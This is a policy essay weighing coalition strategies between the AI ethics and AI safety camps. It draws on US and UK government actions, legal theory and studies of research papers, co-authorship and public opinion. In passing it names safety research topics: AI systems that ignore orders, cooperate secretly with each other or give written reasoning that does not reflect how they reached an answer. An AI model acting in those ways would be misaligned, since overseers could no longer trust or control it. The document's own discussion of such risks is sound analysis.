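The Trump administration distinguished most clearly between the two camps' concerns in the AI plan it published on 23 July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. In it, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidelines on AI risk. (CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the guidelines had never specifically mentioned misinformation.) But the administration also asked officials to evaluate frontier models for their potential use in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it called for research on interpretability, the attempt to understand why a model produces a given output, and on how to keep AI systems under control.

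On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two standards. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump gave the example of an image generator that had changed the race of the Founding Fathers. He described DEI as "an existential threat to reliable AI", and listed unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it had brought into AI. Vendors can meet the second standard by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions, and the order does not regulate private sales.

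The order had critics on both sides. R Street's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* raised free-market concerns about government overreach. Democratic Senator Markey called the order unconstitutional and urged Google's chief executive to fight it.

These decisions are the best evidence for keeping the camps apart. Trump's officials removed what the ethics camp had won but kept part of what the safety camp had won, once they could describe it as national security. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie took the survival of the institute's main work as a sign of bipartisan support. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety and had reason to be encouraging.

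But the safety camp also lost an important requirement when Biden's order ended, which was that companies report their test results. The centre evaluates models "in partnership with" their developers, so it depends on their cooperation. The kind of law safety advocates want would impose an obligation again, and the administration's support for testing doesn't show that it would accept one.

Britain's Labour government made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The government may have been trying to please Washington. Still, a centre-left government also found it convenient to separate security from the ethics camp's concerns, and the institute has continued to test frontier models.

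### Conservative reasons to fear AI

Conservatives who worry about advanced AI usually have different reasons from effective altruists. Some expect that AI companions will weaken marriage and that mass unemployment will take away the dignity of earning a living, and they see superintelligence as the most extreme form of both threats. Others have religious reasons, and church leaders attended the meeting that led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Populists such as Steve Bannon distrust a small, wealthy elite that wants to remake society without asking anyone.

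Others object to the federal government letting AI companies do as they please. In 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, so "giving it free rein and tying states' hands is potentially dangerous". Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida cites the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, to defend his state's power to pass AI laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Republican senators including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn opposed Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

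The national-security argument is the closest to the safety camp's own. Trump's plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does and treats this as a reason not to rely on advanced AI in defence, where lives are at stake. An officer who won't deploy a weapon that might ignore orders and a researcher who fears loss of control can ask for much the same experiments. They may still disagree about whether to build the weapon once the experiments succeed.

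*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* names Hawley, Blackburn, Greene and DeSantis as people safety advocates should be talking to, and notes that Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. Safety advocates lean left, so many of them would have to make an effort to meet such people. Tailoring the message is also risky. Telling conservatives that AI is a weapon of the liberal elite may persuade them, but it may also lead liberals who hear it to see AI as useful to their own side.

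Allies on the right would not necessarily put catastrophic risk first either. A senator worried about chatbots and children could stop after passing a law on that issue, just as a union could stop after a law on jobs. Anyone who rejects a coalition with the left for fear of dilution should have the same fear about one with the right. Republican partners are useful because they bring votes in Congress, and much less because they share the safety camp's priorities.

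The right is also divided. Lexington Institute's *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement* quotes a critic who accused the signatories of a pro-family manifesto on technology of wanting "sweeping government interventions" to slow the pace of change. Safety advocates who court pro-family conservatives will face this opposition from other Republicans whatever they say about discrimination.

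### What a coalition would have to leave out

A joint platform need not repel Republicans on every subject. Cruz fought broad AI regulation, but he also co-sponsored a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to get sexual deepfakes taken down, and another to keep children off social media. His complaint that large companies use regulation to protect themselves is about corporate power. Rules on children, jobs and concentrated power could attract both ethics advocates and some conservatives, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration did.

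Two of the ethics camp's concerns, discrimination and disinformation, cause most of the difficulty. Republicans associate concern about disinformation with attempts to censor them, and a safety group could probably leave the issue out of its platform without losing its civil-rights allies. Leaving out discrimination would be harder, since it is the reason many people joined the ethics camp. The Declaration, which Bannon could support, does not mention discrimination.

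To ethics advocates, this strategy looks like asking the people AI already harms to keep quiet. Smith objected to NIST's new instructions because researchers can measure bias in a model, whatever politicians call it. If a hiring program scores identical applications differently depending on the applicants' names, the program is faulty. An ally who agrees not to mention that fault so that a senator will vote for audits of something else treats it as unimportant. Maréchal would presumably refuse such a deal on principle.

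The wording of the clause could matter as much as its inclusion, and the right wording may narrow the disagreement. Trump's own order condemns discrimination on the basis of race or sex. A rule that forbids software to score people by race protects white applicants as well as black ones, and some conservatives might accept it in those terms. They would be less likely to accept a duty to investigate every difference in outcomes between groups, which many civil-rights advocates want.

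### Did the link cause the hostility?

Republican attacks on AI safety may not have depended on its connection with equity, because a group that worked only on catastrophic risk was attacked too. The Centre for the Governance of AI is a British organisation that studies how companies and governments should manage the dangers of frontier models. In late 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether it had broken the law on foreign agents. He wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* that the centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing its inclusion of unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. That week the centre was co-hosting a conference on safety frameworks for frontier models.

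Cruz's main objections were about European influence, the cost of regulation to Texas companies and the race with China, none of which depends on civil rights. His proposed moratorium was aimed at state regulation of AI in general, so it threatened narrow safety laws as well as laws against discrimination. Vance also mocked safety itself. The connection with equity mostly gave politicians like these a useful word for their attacks. Cruz could still have called safety groups' proposals European, or a gift to China, if those groups had never spoken to a civil-rights organisation.

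The connection mattered more for people who had no particular interest in regulating AI. ADF campaigns on religious liberty and free speech, and its records request to the AI Safety Institute was largely a search for words such as "misinformation" and "bias". It probably would not have taken an interest in an agency that only tested whether models could help make nerve gas. MRC Free Speech America likewise objected to Biden's order as censorship. The issues of equity and disinformation probably brought the safety camp some opponents it would not otherwise have had, though a records request and a place on a list matter much less than a senator's opposition.

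The fact that the institute's testing survived is harder to interpret. Officials may have accepted the work once they had removed the language they disliked. But officials who worry about Chinese cyberattacks would have wanted the tests anyway, and might have protected them under any name. The administration changed the language and the priorities at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects.

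Staying out of a coalition would protect the safety camp only partly, because its opponents can connect it with the left without a joint platform. Cruz made the connection by citing a funder, a research contract and the word "inequality". In 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he criticized the Future of Privacy Forum for joining the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside partners, which was supposed to promote "fairness". A signed platform would still make such attacks easier to write and harder to deny.

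Cruz was probably never going to vote for a frontier-model law, so a coalition would lose little by offending him. The senators who matter are those, like Hawley and Blackburn, who distrust the AI companies and might support such a law. Whether a clause on discrimination would lose their votes depends on what it requires. The bill's sponsors could show them a draft before deciding whether to include the clause.

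## The case for cooperation without merger

On the middle view, AI ethics and AI safety advocates keep separate organisations, cooperate where they want the same thing and act separately elsewhere. If they have never promised each other a shared platform, they can settle policy questions one clause at a time.

Two academic proposals describe in detail how the two fields could cooperate without merging. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows an idea from constitutional law to explain how people who disagree about AI can set the disagreement aside and back the same policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead want researchers from both fields to work on shared problems and openly record where they disagree.

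### Agreeing on the law and not on the reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges may both hold that the police needed a warrant to search a house, one because she values privacy and the other because he distrusts the state. They can decide the case on the ground that these officers had no warrant, without either having to persuade the other about why warrants matter. When people disagree about an abstraction, Sunstein advises moving to something more particular.

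People can also agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, even though they would decide actual cases differently (Sunstein, 2007, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*). Such formulas make it possible to write a constitution but, according to the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), they can also conceal how much people disagree about particular cases. "AI should be safe" is a formula of this kind.

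Stix and Maas apply the idea to "near-term" and "long-term" experts on AI policy, who correspond roughly to the ethics and safety camps. They set two conditions. First, the disagreement must be unlikely to be settled soon, or people must lack the time to reason through it. Second, both sides must want to solve the same urgent practical problem. The disagreement over how likely people are to lose control of AI meets the first condition for now.

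One example is a norm that researchers should consider misuse before they publish. Some people want it because they fear fraud, disinformation or the abuse of vulnerable groups, and others because they fear that routinely publishing everything will one day release a system nobody can control. To agree on a norm, the two groups would first accept that they won't resolve that difference this year. They would then look for a rule that both could support for their own reasons, and write it precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a laboratory had followed it. They would leave out any preamble about which danger matters more.

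Stix and Maas suggest that the two camps could also cooperate on military AI, disinformation, and hidden manipulation and surveillance. Activists from both camps had already worked together on military AI. One camp opposes hidden manipulation and surveillance as an attack on autonomy today, while the other fears that a future government could use such tools to fix its values in place forever.

Disinformation now looks like a poor choice of issue to cooperate on in the United States, because Republicans associate the subject with censorship. But Stix and Maas were right to warn that the political mood might shift and make progress much harder, and that talk of an arms race was becoming more common.

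Supporters of cooperation without merger expect agreements between the two camps to produce laws that last. A rule that both camps accept has to work whether or not AI becomes far more powerful, because one camp expects that and the other doubts it. This is an advantage over a rule drafted by only one camp, though it is harder to achieve in a legal text than to state as an aim.

### Three precedents

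Stix and Maas support their case with the history of three other technologies, including nanotechnology. In 2003 Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in public over whether machines could ever build things molecule by molecule. The exchange left people with an exaggerated impression of nanotechnology as a deeply divided field, and Stix and Maas think it may have reduced the field's political influence.

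Biologists handled recombinant DNA better. After learning to splice genes from one organism into another, they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared safety standards. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists worked together against anti-ballistic missile systems. They agreed on concrete goals and built relationships with American officials and Soviet scientists, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

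The nanotechnology dispute most resembles the one over AI, because Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley disagreed about what the technology could ever do. It is also the weakest evidence, since nobody knows what a united field would have achieved. At Asilomar, scientists were mostly making rules for their own laboratories, whereas AI campaigners have to persuade legislators to regulate other people.

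The missile-defence campaign did change government policy, but it doesn't quite fit the theory. By Stix and Maas's own account, its members developed a new understanding of nuclear deterrence and taught it to policymakers, so they agreed on the reasons as well as the conclusion. The best of the three precedents therefore shows what experts can do when they agree, but provides little evidence about what they can do when they cooperate despite their disagreements.

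### Where such an agreement breaks down

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement without shared reasons is brittle, because nobody has worked out when it stops applying. Suppose both camps support a rule that lets companies keep the most dangerous models secret. If only three companies turn out to have such models, ethics advocates may decide that secrecy has become a source of corporate power and demand openness, just as safety advocates ask for more secrecy. The alliance would then end even though neither side had broken the agreement.

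The agreement is also a stopgap. If two groups settle quickly on one policy, they may end a discussion that would have led both to prefer another. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others may contest their assumptions that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying dispute is intractable.

Stix and Maas think the worst outcome is an agreement that is too abstract, a kind Sunstein described, and they advise the camps to stay close to concrete policies. A certification scheme with named tests is specific enough to act on. A statement like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, and once people have signed it they find it harder to raise their differences.

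They don't propose that the communities "fully merge". Some projects will matter to only one group, and they think a research field benefits from variety.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify researchers' behaviour along two dimensions. *Engagement* is how directly someone addresses the other field's arguments, and *integration* is how far they bring both fields' concerns into one framework. High and low values of each give four modes:

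- Radical confrontation is an attempt to discredit the other field. It can expose whose money sets the agenda, but it can also turn into speculation about people's motives.
- Disengagement is a refusal to discuss the dispute, perhaps because the technical work seems more important or the quarrel looks like mere drama. It may protect a researcher's funding from politics, and it leaves each side's stereotypes of the other intact.
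- In compartmentalized coexistence, people share a conference or a project and divide the labour ("you handle fairness, we handle alignment") without asking how the parts fit together. Problems that belong to both fields can go unnoticed.
- Critical bridging means mapping the disagreements that won't go away while building lasting cooperation on selected problems. Researchers might attack the same model together, each looking for a different kind of failure, or design an evaluation jointly.

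A workshop at Stanford in November 2023 attempted something like critical bridging. It brought together safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

"Bridging" could mean connecting the two communities, reconciling their worldviews or working on the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend only the last. One reason is that they doubted the communities could or should combine. Another is that they were studying papers, and finding out whether people can work together or reconcile their moral outlooks would take interviews and fieldwork. Working on shared problems also requires less of people, since a longtermist and a critic of longtermism can test the same benchmark without discussing future generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect that this joint work may later bring the communities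 closer.

They argue for critical bridging but don't call it the best way to handle the main tensions between the fields. They also write that compartmentalized coexistence could help divergent groups build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators. Someone planning a campaign could therefore accept their whole analysis and still choose coexistence. Stix and Maas's agreements, which set the dispute aside, are closer to coexistence than to bridging.

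### How often researchers engage with the other field

To see how common each mode is, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences. For the 1,780 safety papers, they extended an existing collection with work from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety.

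They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score its engagement and integration from 1 to 4. A paper that never addresses the other field gets 1 for engagement, and one whose central topic is the other field's positions gets 4. The scale has no midpoint, because a model that is unsure might choose it too often. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low. The full text of 19 papers was unavailable, which left 3,536:

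| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from ethics. Safety papers are more likely to try to bridge the two fields. But the counts are small (26 confrontational papers from ethics and 6 from safety), and such papers are very rare in both fields.

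The overall disengagement rate of 95.4% overstates the hostility between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they measure it by low scores. A mathematician who proves a theorem about fair classification and never mentions loss of control can therefore count as disengaged without having refused anything. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and there was probably no reason for most of them to do so.

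How far to trust the model's scores is a separate matter. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>observed</sub> − *p*<sub>chance</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>chance</sub>)

If two raters agree on 80% of papers and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. The first comparison between the researchers' scores and the model's gave a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. The researchers then read the model's explanations wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their scores if the explanations convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures may reflect better judgement, but they no longer measure independent agreement.

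The check also covered only 100 of the papers the model had classed as disengaged, though these were most of the papers in the study. It covered all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes. If the model was wrong about 2% of the disengaged papers, about 67 papers belong elsewhere, which is more than all the critical bridging papers it found. So the study shows that engagement is rare, but the exact ranking of the rare modes is less certain.

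### Where the topics meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labelled the risks and remedies in each paper by hand. Besides their common interest in transparency, reproducibility and governance, both fields study malicious use and how systems behave on data unlike their training data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the overlap most striking in methods for learning what people value and getting AI systems to act on it.

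Ethics and safety researchers often ask different questions about the same topic. Ethics researchers who study explanations ask whether a rejected applicant could act on one, while safety researchers try to work out which internal mechanism produced a model's answer. On governance, ethics papers are mainly about who is liable and accountable, and safety papers are mainly about keeping a system reliable throughout its life. A legislator would need separate bills to meet both fields' requests for "better governance".

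Some topics get little attention outside one field. Facial recognition, software that manages workers, automated decisions that can't be appealed, and the involvement of affected people in design are almost entirely ethics topics. Only safety researchers write much about agents that improve themselves, secret cooperation between AI systems, or models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

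The two fields engage each other most directly over the values an AI system should have. Moral reasoning is a topic of about 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, but only 10% of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers typically apply a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, to an ethical question, such as whose preferences to use. The confrontational papers argue that no one can combine contested values into a single target. A joint project on values could therefore easily lead to either cooperation or conflict.

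Auditing is more promising for a campaign, but bridging researchers in the two fields don't take it up equally. A second language model sorted the rare papers into themes. It found public oversight, including audits and incident reports, in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics. The theme also appeared in 7 of the 26 confrontational papers from ethics. In these counts, ethics researchers who write about oversight while discussing AI safety tend to be attacking AI safety. The counts are tiny and nobody independently checked the model's sorting, so they only suggest a difficulty.

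The fields may be converging. Over the years, the language of safety papers has moved toward that of ethics papers more than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the recent part of this trend could come from researchers using the same AI writing tools.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration rather than content. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. In a test, this filter caught most relevant papers but also many irrelevant ones, so they had a language model judge whether each remaining paper was about either field, which left 6,442. They then scored each paper and each author by the proportion of matched terms that were safety terms.

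Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms includes "interpretability" and "red teaming", while their ethics list includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation". A paper proposing regulation to prevent human extinction would count as a mixture of the two, although few people in AI ethics would recognise it as theirs. The method is therefore least reliable on governance and regulation, the subject that matters most for a political alliance.

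In the study, 83% of co-authorship links stay within one field. If researchers chose co-authors without regard to field, around half would, since the groups are of similar size. But part of the difference comes from the method. The study labels authors by the words in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels will tend to match. The separation is probably real, since the fields have different conferences and training, but the 83% figure overstates it.

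The existing links between the two fields seem to depend on very few people. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that communication between the fields is fragile and would suffer badly if a few people left.

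The paper's control test makes this less alarming. When the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network, regardless of field, so losing them would damage collaboration within AI safety too.

Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected at that distance, compared with 23.6% within safety. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers. After seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

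Roytburg and Miller go further than cooperation and call for a single "unified" discipline, with joint conference tracks and benchmarks that test both whether a model resists misuse and whether it treats groups fairly. These tracks and benchmarks would be just as useful if the two fields stayed separate.

### From research papers to political alliances

Research papers are a poor guide to who will campaign together. Co-authors need compatible methods and months of shared work, while organisations that sign a letter need only agree on its text. The American Federation of Teachers and the Future of Life Institute backed the same declaration without having written a paper together. Conversely, two researchers may write about the same failure of transparency but support opposite bills, because one wants companies to publish their models and the other wants companies to keep them private.

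The maps also omit most of the political actors. Trade unions and consumer groups rarely publish at AI conferences. The 35 organisations behind the safety collection include Meta and Google but not the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI or PauseAI, which do much of the campaigning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave out funding and lobbying, and say these may be the main causes of radical confrontation.

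The maps are more useful for finding experts and areas of agreement. A campaign for a law on audits needs experts who can explain both discrimination tests and tests for dangerous capabilities. The bridging papers show who these experts are and how few of them there are. They also show where the two fields already have some basis for a joint technical position. For example, researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks fail to measure what their makers claim, which would matter to a legislator deciding which tests a company must pass.

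Surveys offer more direct evidence of whether people would cooperate. Bo and colleagues found that 77 of their 93 respondents identified with more than one area of research. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers rated the seriousness of four risks similarly, and all three groups placed human extinction and biased decisions above the other two. This suggests some common ground, but most respondents came from a conference that aims to attract both camps, and people who want nothing to do with the other side are unlikely to have attended.

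Even people who attended the conference had complaints. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. One interviewee said the conference's attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another said "the safety groups have money and presence". Ethics organisations have the same worry about safety groups' money and presence in political coalitions, and it evidently persists when the subject is only research.

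### Too weak to win

Stix and Maas assume that a community has far more influence when it acts as a united front. Advocates of a single coalition can reply that, if this is true, separate agreements on separate policies would achieve less than a coalition would.

The objection to cooperating without merging is strongest when a bill changes. Suppose both camps support a law that makes companies report serious incidents. Late in the session, the governor offers to sign it if it covers only incidents that kill many people. The safety groups could accept that, but the ethics groups would lose everything they wanted. Allies who have never discussed their reasons have no agreed way to answer the governor and may have only days to find one. A standing coalition could at least have decided in advance which clauses it would defend.

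Critical bridging offers a remedy that doesn't require a shared platform. Groups that write down their disagreements at the start can also write down which amendments would end their support. The governor could still split them, but each group would know what its partner would do, and the governor might learn that the narrower bill had fewer supporters. This would take more work than signing a joint letter, but much less than agreeing on a programme.

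Cooperation without merger may also favour mild laws. Companies often mind least the policies that people can support for any reason, such as disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. Supporting strict liability or a halt to frontier development requires accepting a particular view of the danger, so an incompletely theorized agreement will seldom include either. Separate organisations can still campaign for these stronger measures on their own. A coalition could have won them only if its members agreed to them, and a shared platform would not create that agreement.

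### Borrowing the other side's words

Some critics fear that cooperation lets one camp take over the other's language and leave its demands behind. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, made this argument in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), after Vice President Harris included harm to vulnerable communities in her account of AI safety. He called her move smart politics and urged people who care about present harms to resist it. He thought that under the heading of "safe AI" they would win audits, standards and reporting rules, but lose the chance to challenge surveillance and the decline of workers' power.

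Chen took a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this implied some state violence was lawful, and that reformers ended up improving police procedure instead of opposing the violence itself. The comparison is suggestive, but ethics advocates have often asked for procedural rules too, as they did in Colorado. Still, the shared label did little to protect their gains after Trump took office.

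People on the other side also suspect that the shared word helps their rivals. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana said that the "purposeful confusion of terms" helped people who are "obsessed with the DEI stuff".

Both suspicions have some basis in the history of the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare current usage with that of safety engineers, for whom a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice and human extinction are both later additions, so neither camp can claim to be defending the original meaning. When the governments at the 2023 AI summit published a declaration that included human rights and development goals, the philosopher John Tasioulas objected that safety now covered "Pretty much all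 values under the sun".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would make the broad meaning of AI safety official by defining the field as the effort to prevent or reduce any harm from AI. The field would then include bias and privacy as much as loss of control, and people would judge each piece of work on its merits. This would make the boundary between the ethics and safety camps pointless. But the definition would also make ethics researchers part of a field that others founded and fund, which is what critics fear from a political merger.

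Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures modestly support the fear of borrowing. Papers that confront, coexist with or bridge to the other field seem more likely than disengaged papers to discuss discrimination as a risk (42% to 50%, compared with 35%), but less likely to work on methods for making systems fairer (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). The differences are individually too small to be statistically significant, and they appear in papers that confront the other field, the approach ethics papers favour, as well as in those that coexist with or bridge to it.

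Precise wording would reduce the problem. Fearnley and Habli think the wider meaning of safety could push developers to say exactly which harms they have considered, how they have reduced them and for whom. A joint letter could likewise name discrimination in hiring and loss of control as separate dangers and list their remedies separately, so that readers could quickly see if either lacked one.

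## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

If warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, ethics scholars have good reason to refuse even a joint letter. The warnings could reduce some kinds of attention but not others. The public might worry less about discrimination, journalists and legislators might give it less time, or funders might spend less on it. Researchers have tested the effect on public worry in large experiments. The evidence on the press, legislatures and funders is mainly counts of what received attention, and these rarely show which topics lost attention.

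### What the public worries about

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the largest experiments, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

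One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. In the February study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the May study, they rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. Participants in the June study gave all three ratings.

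The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If worry were a fixed quantity, ratings of present harms should have fallen. These are the effects of the extinction headlines on those ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
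| Capability | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the first result is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it goes against the distraction claim.

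An ethics scholar can fairly point to the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the threshold. The June study did not replicate it, and the 95% interval implied by its figures, roughly −0.18 to +0.40, excludes a fall that large. Unlike the May study, the June one had no British participants, and it asked each person to rate all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of one picked at random. Even so, a simple average of the two results is a fall of only about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

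People also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even just after reading about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post sympathetic to AI safety, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

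Her caution is justified, because a rating doesn't force anyone to choose. A participant can give both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten and still want Congress to deal with extinction first. The experiments also tested five headlines in one sitting, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. And because the control group read no headlines, the comparison can't detect what readers miss when a story about extinction takes the place of one about a biased hiring program.

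Daniel Friedrich ran a much smaller survey of 82 students in 2023, as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about AI bias, with a correlation of 0.28. Those who answered the safety questions first expressed more support for policies against bias. Asking about bias first did not significantly change the answers about safety.

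With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.47. The order of the questions may also have encouraged consistent answers, since someone who has just called AI dangerous may feel awkward dismissing bias a minute later. The survey slightly supports the idea that worries about AI reinforce each other, but it isn't enough to establish this on its own.

Nobody appears to have repeated either study independently or run a large experiment designed to test the reverse effect. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still treats the issue as contested. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less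 visible.

### From opinions to calendars and budgets

A person can add a worry without giving one up, but a committee has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a yearly budget. Let *T* be the total number of hearings on AI and *s* the share about catastrophe. Present harms then get

*T*(1 − *s*).

Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year, all on present harms, and then begins to give a fifth of its hearings to catastrophe. If it still holds ten, the number on present harms drops to eight. If alarm about AI persuades the chair to hold fifteen, the number rises to twelve. Present harms lose hearings only if the total grows too little to make up for the share given to catastrophe, which in this example means by less than 25%. Häggström thinks the idea of a fixed pool of attention is mostly a misunderstanding. That is a claim about how the total responds to alarm, and a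 survey of the public measures neither the total nor the share given to catastrophe.

Public opinion is also only loosely connected to these decisions. A committee chair may listen to a governor, a large employer or a well-prepared lobbyist before the average voter. One wealthy donor can change a research field's budget without any change in the polls. So public concern about discrimination could stay high while bills against it wait for a hearing. Those bills could also advance while public concern stayed low, if legislators who became interested in AI because of extinction risk then learned about hiring software.

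### News coverage

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 7.2% covered existential risks, a category that included loss of control. Discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0%, privacy in 13.6% and economic harms in 25.3%. Of the six main categories, only environmental harm, at 1.9%, got less coverage than existential risk.

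Those shares are approximate. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. They used a language model to sort the harms, and about 15% of the 1,060 decisions they checked were plainly wrong. They also counted a front-page story and a short item equally. Still, if the press were preoccupied with extinction, the errors would have to be very lopsided to hide it.

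The total amount of alarm also seems to have grown. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the chatbot's release and finds that the share using the language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, an increase of nearly a fifth. If existential risk takes up 7.2% of the coverage of AI's harms, that coverage would need to grow by only about 8% to make room for it without reducing coverage of other harms. The two studies used different articles and definitions, so the comparison is rough. Much of the new alarm was also vague, with more references to unspecified "AI risks", which do little to help someone whom a program wrongly turned down for a job.

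For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of these, 31 argued mainly about a short-term risk, 11 about a long-term or existential one, and 32 about neither. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but warnings about short-term risks increased more. All 11 long-term pieces were by academics or people in industry, and none were by politicians or campaign groups.

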